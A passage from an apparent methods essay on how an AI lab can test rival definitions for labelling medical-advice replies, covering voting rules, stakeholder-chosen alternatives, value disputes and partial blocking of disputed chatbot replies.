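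Both papers favour listing all the reasonable choices and reporting the full range of results. For the medical-advice classifier, the team might consider two wordings of the question, three voting rules (one, two or three votes out of three) and two ways to treat "depends on the patient". These choices produce twelve definitions but require only two rounds of labelling, because the team can recalculate the labels for the other definitions from the raw votes it kept.

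Before relabeling anything, the team should write down the rival definitions it will test, the topics it will examine separately, and the size of difference that would change its plans. Each rival should be a definition that somebody would want the lab to use. The team can take some from its own list of rejected alternatives or from another company's published policy. But it shouldn't choose them all, because people who wrote a definition are badly placed to see what is wrong with it. At least one should be chosen by someone who expects to be worse off under the current definition. Here that might be an emergency doctor who treats overdoses, or a patient with chronic pain who is tired of refusals. The lab could reject a rival as unworkable, provided it publishes the rival and the reason.

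### When two good definitions give two models

If no objection rules out either definition and the models still differ, the lab should ask what the supporters of each definition disagree about. If they want to use the model for different purposes, the lab can train two models. For example, an insurer and a clinic might reasonably want different predictions about the same patients. If they disagree about a fact, such as how often people who follow a certain kind of advice end up in hospital, the lab should follow up on the disputed items and treat its current choice of definition as provisional.

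If the two sides disagree about values, further testing won't help, and someone with the authority to decide must do so. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that when several targets are each reasonable, a combination of them is arguably reasonable too. Combining them can be a fair compromise, but choosing the weights is another value judgment, and the result can be decisions that neither side would defend.

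A lab may also be able to handle the disputed items differently from those that both definitions flag. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies about medicine a day. A classifier trained under the two-vote rule would block 300 of them, and one trained under the one-vote rule would block the same 300 plus 200 more. The company could block the 300 and show the other 200 with a prominent suggestion to check with a pharmacist. It should still publish the figure of 200, because how those replies are handled depends on its choice of definition. A hospital with one free bed can't compromise in this way, so its choice of definition decides which patient gets the bed.
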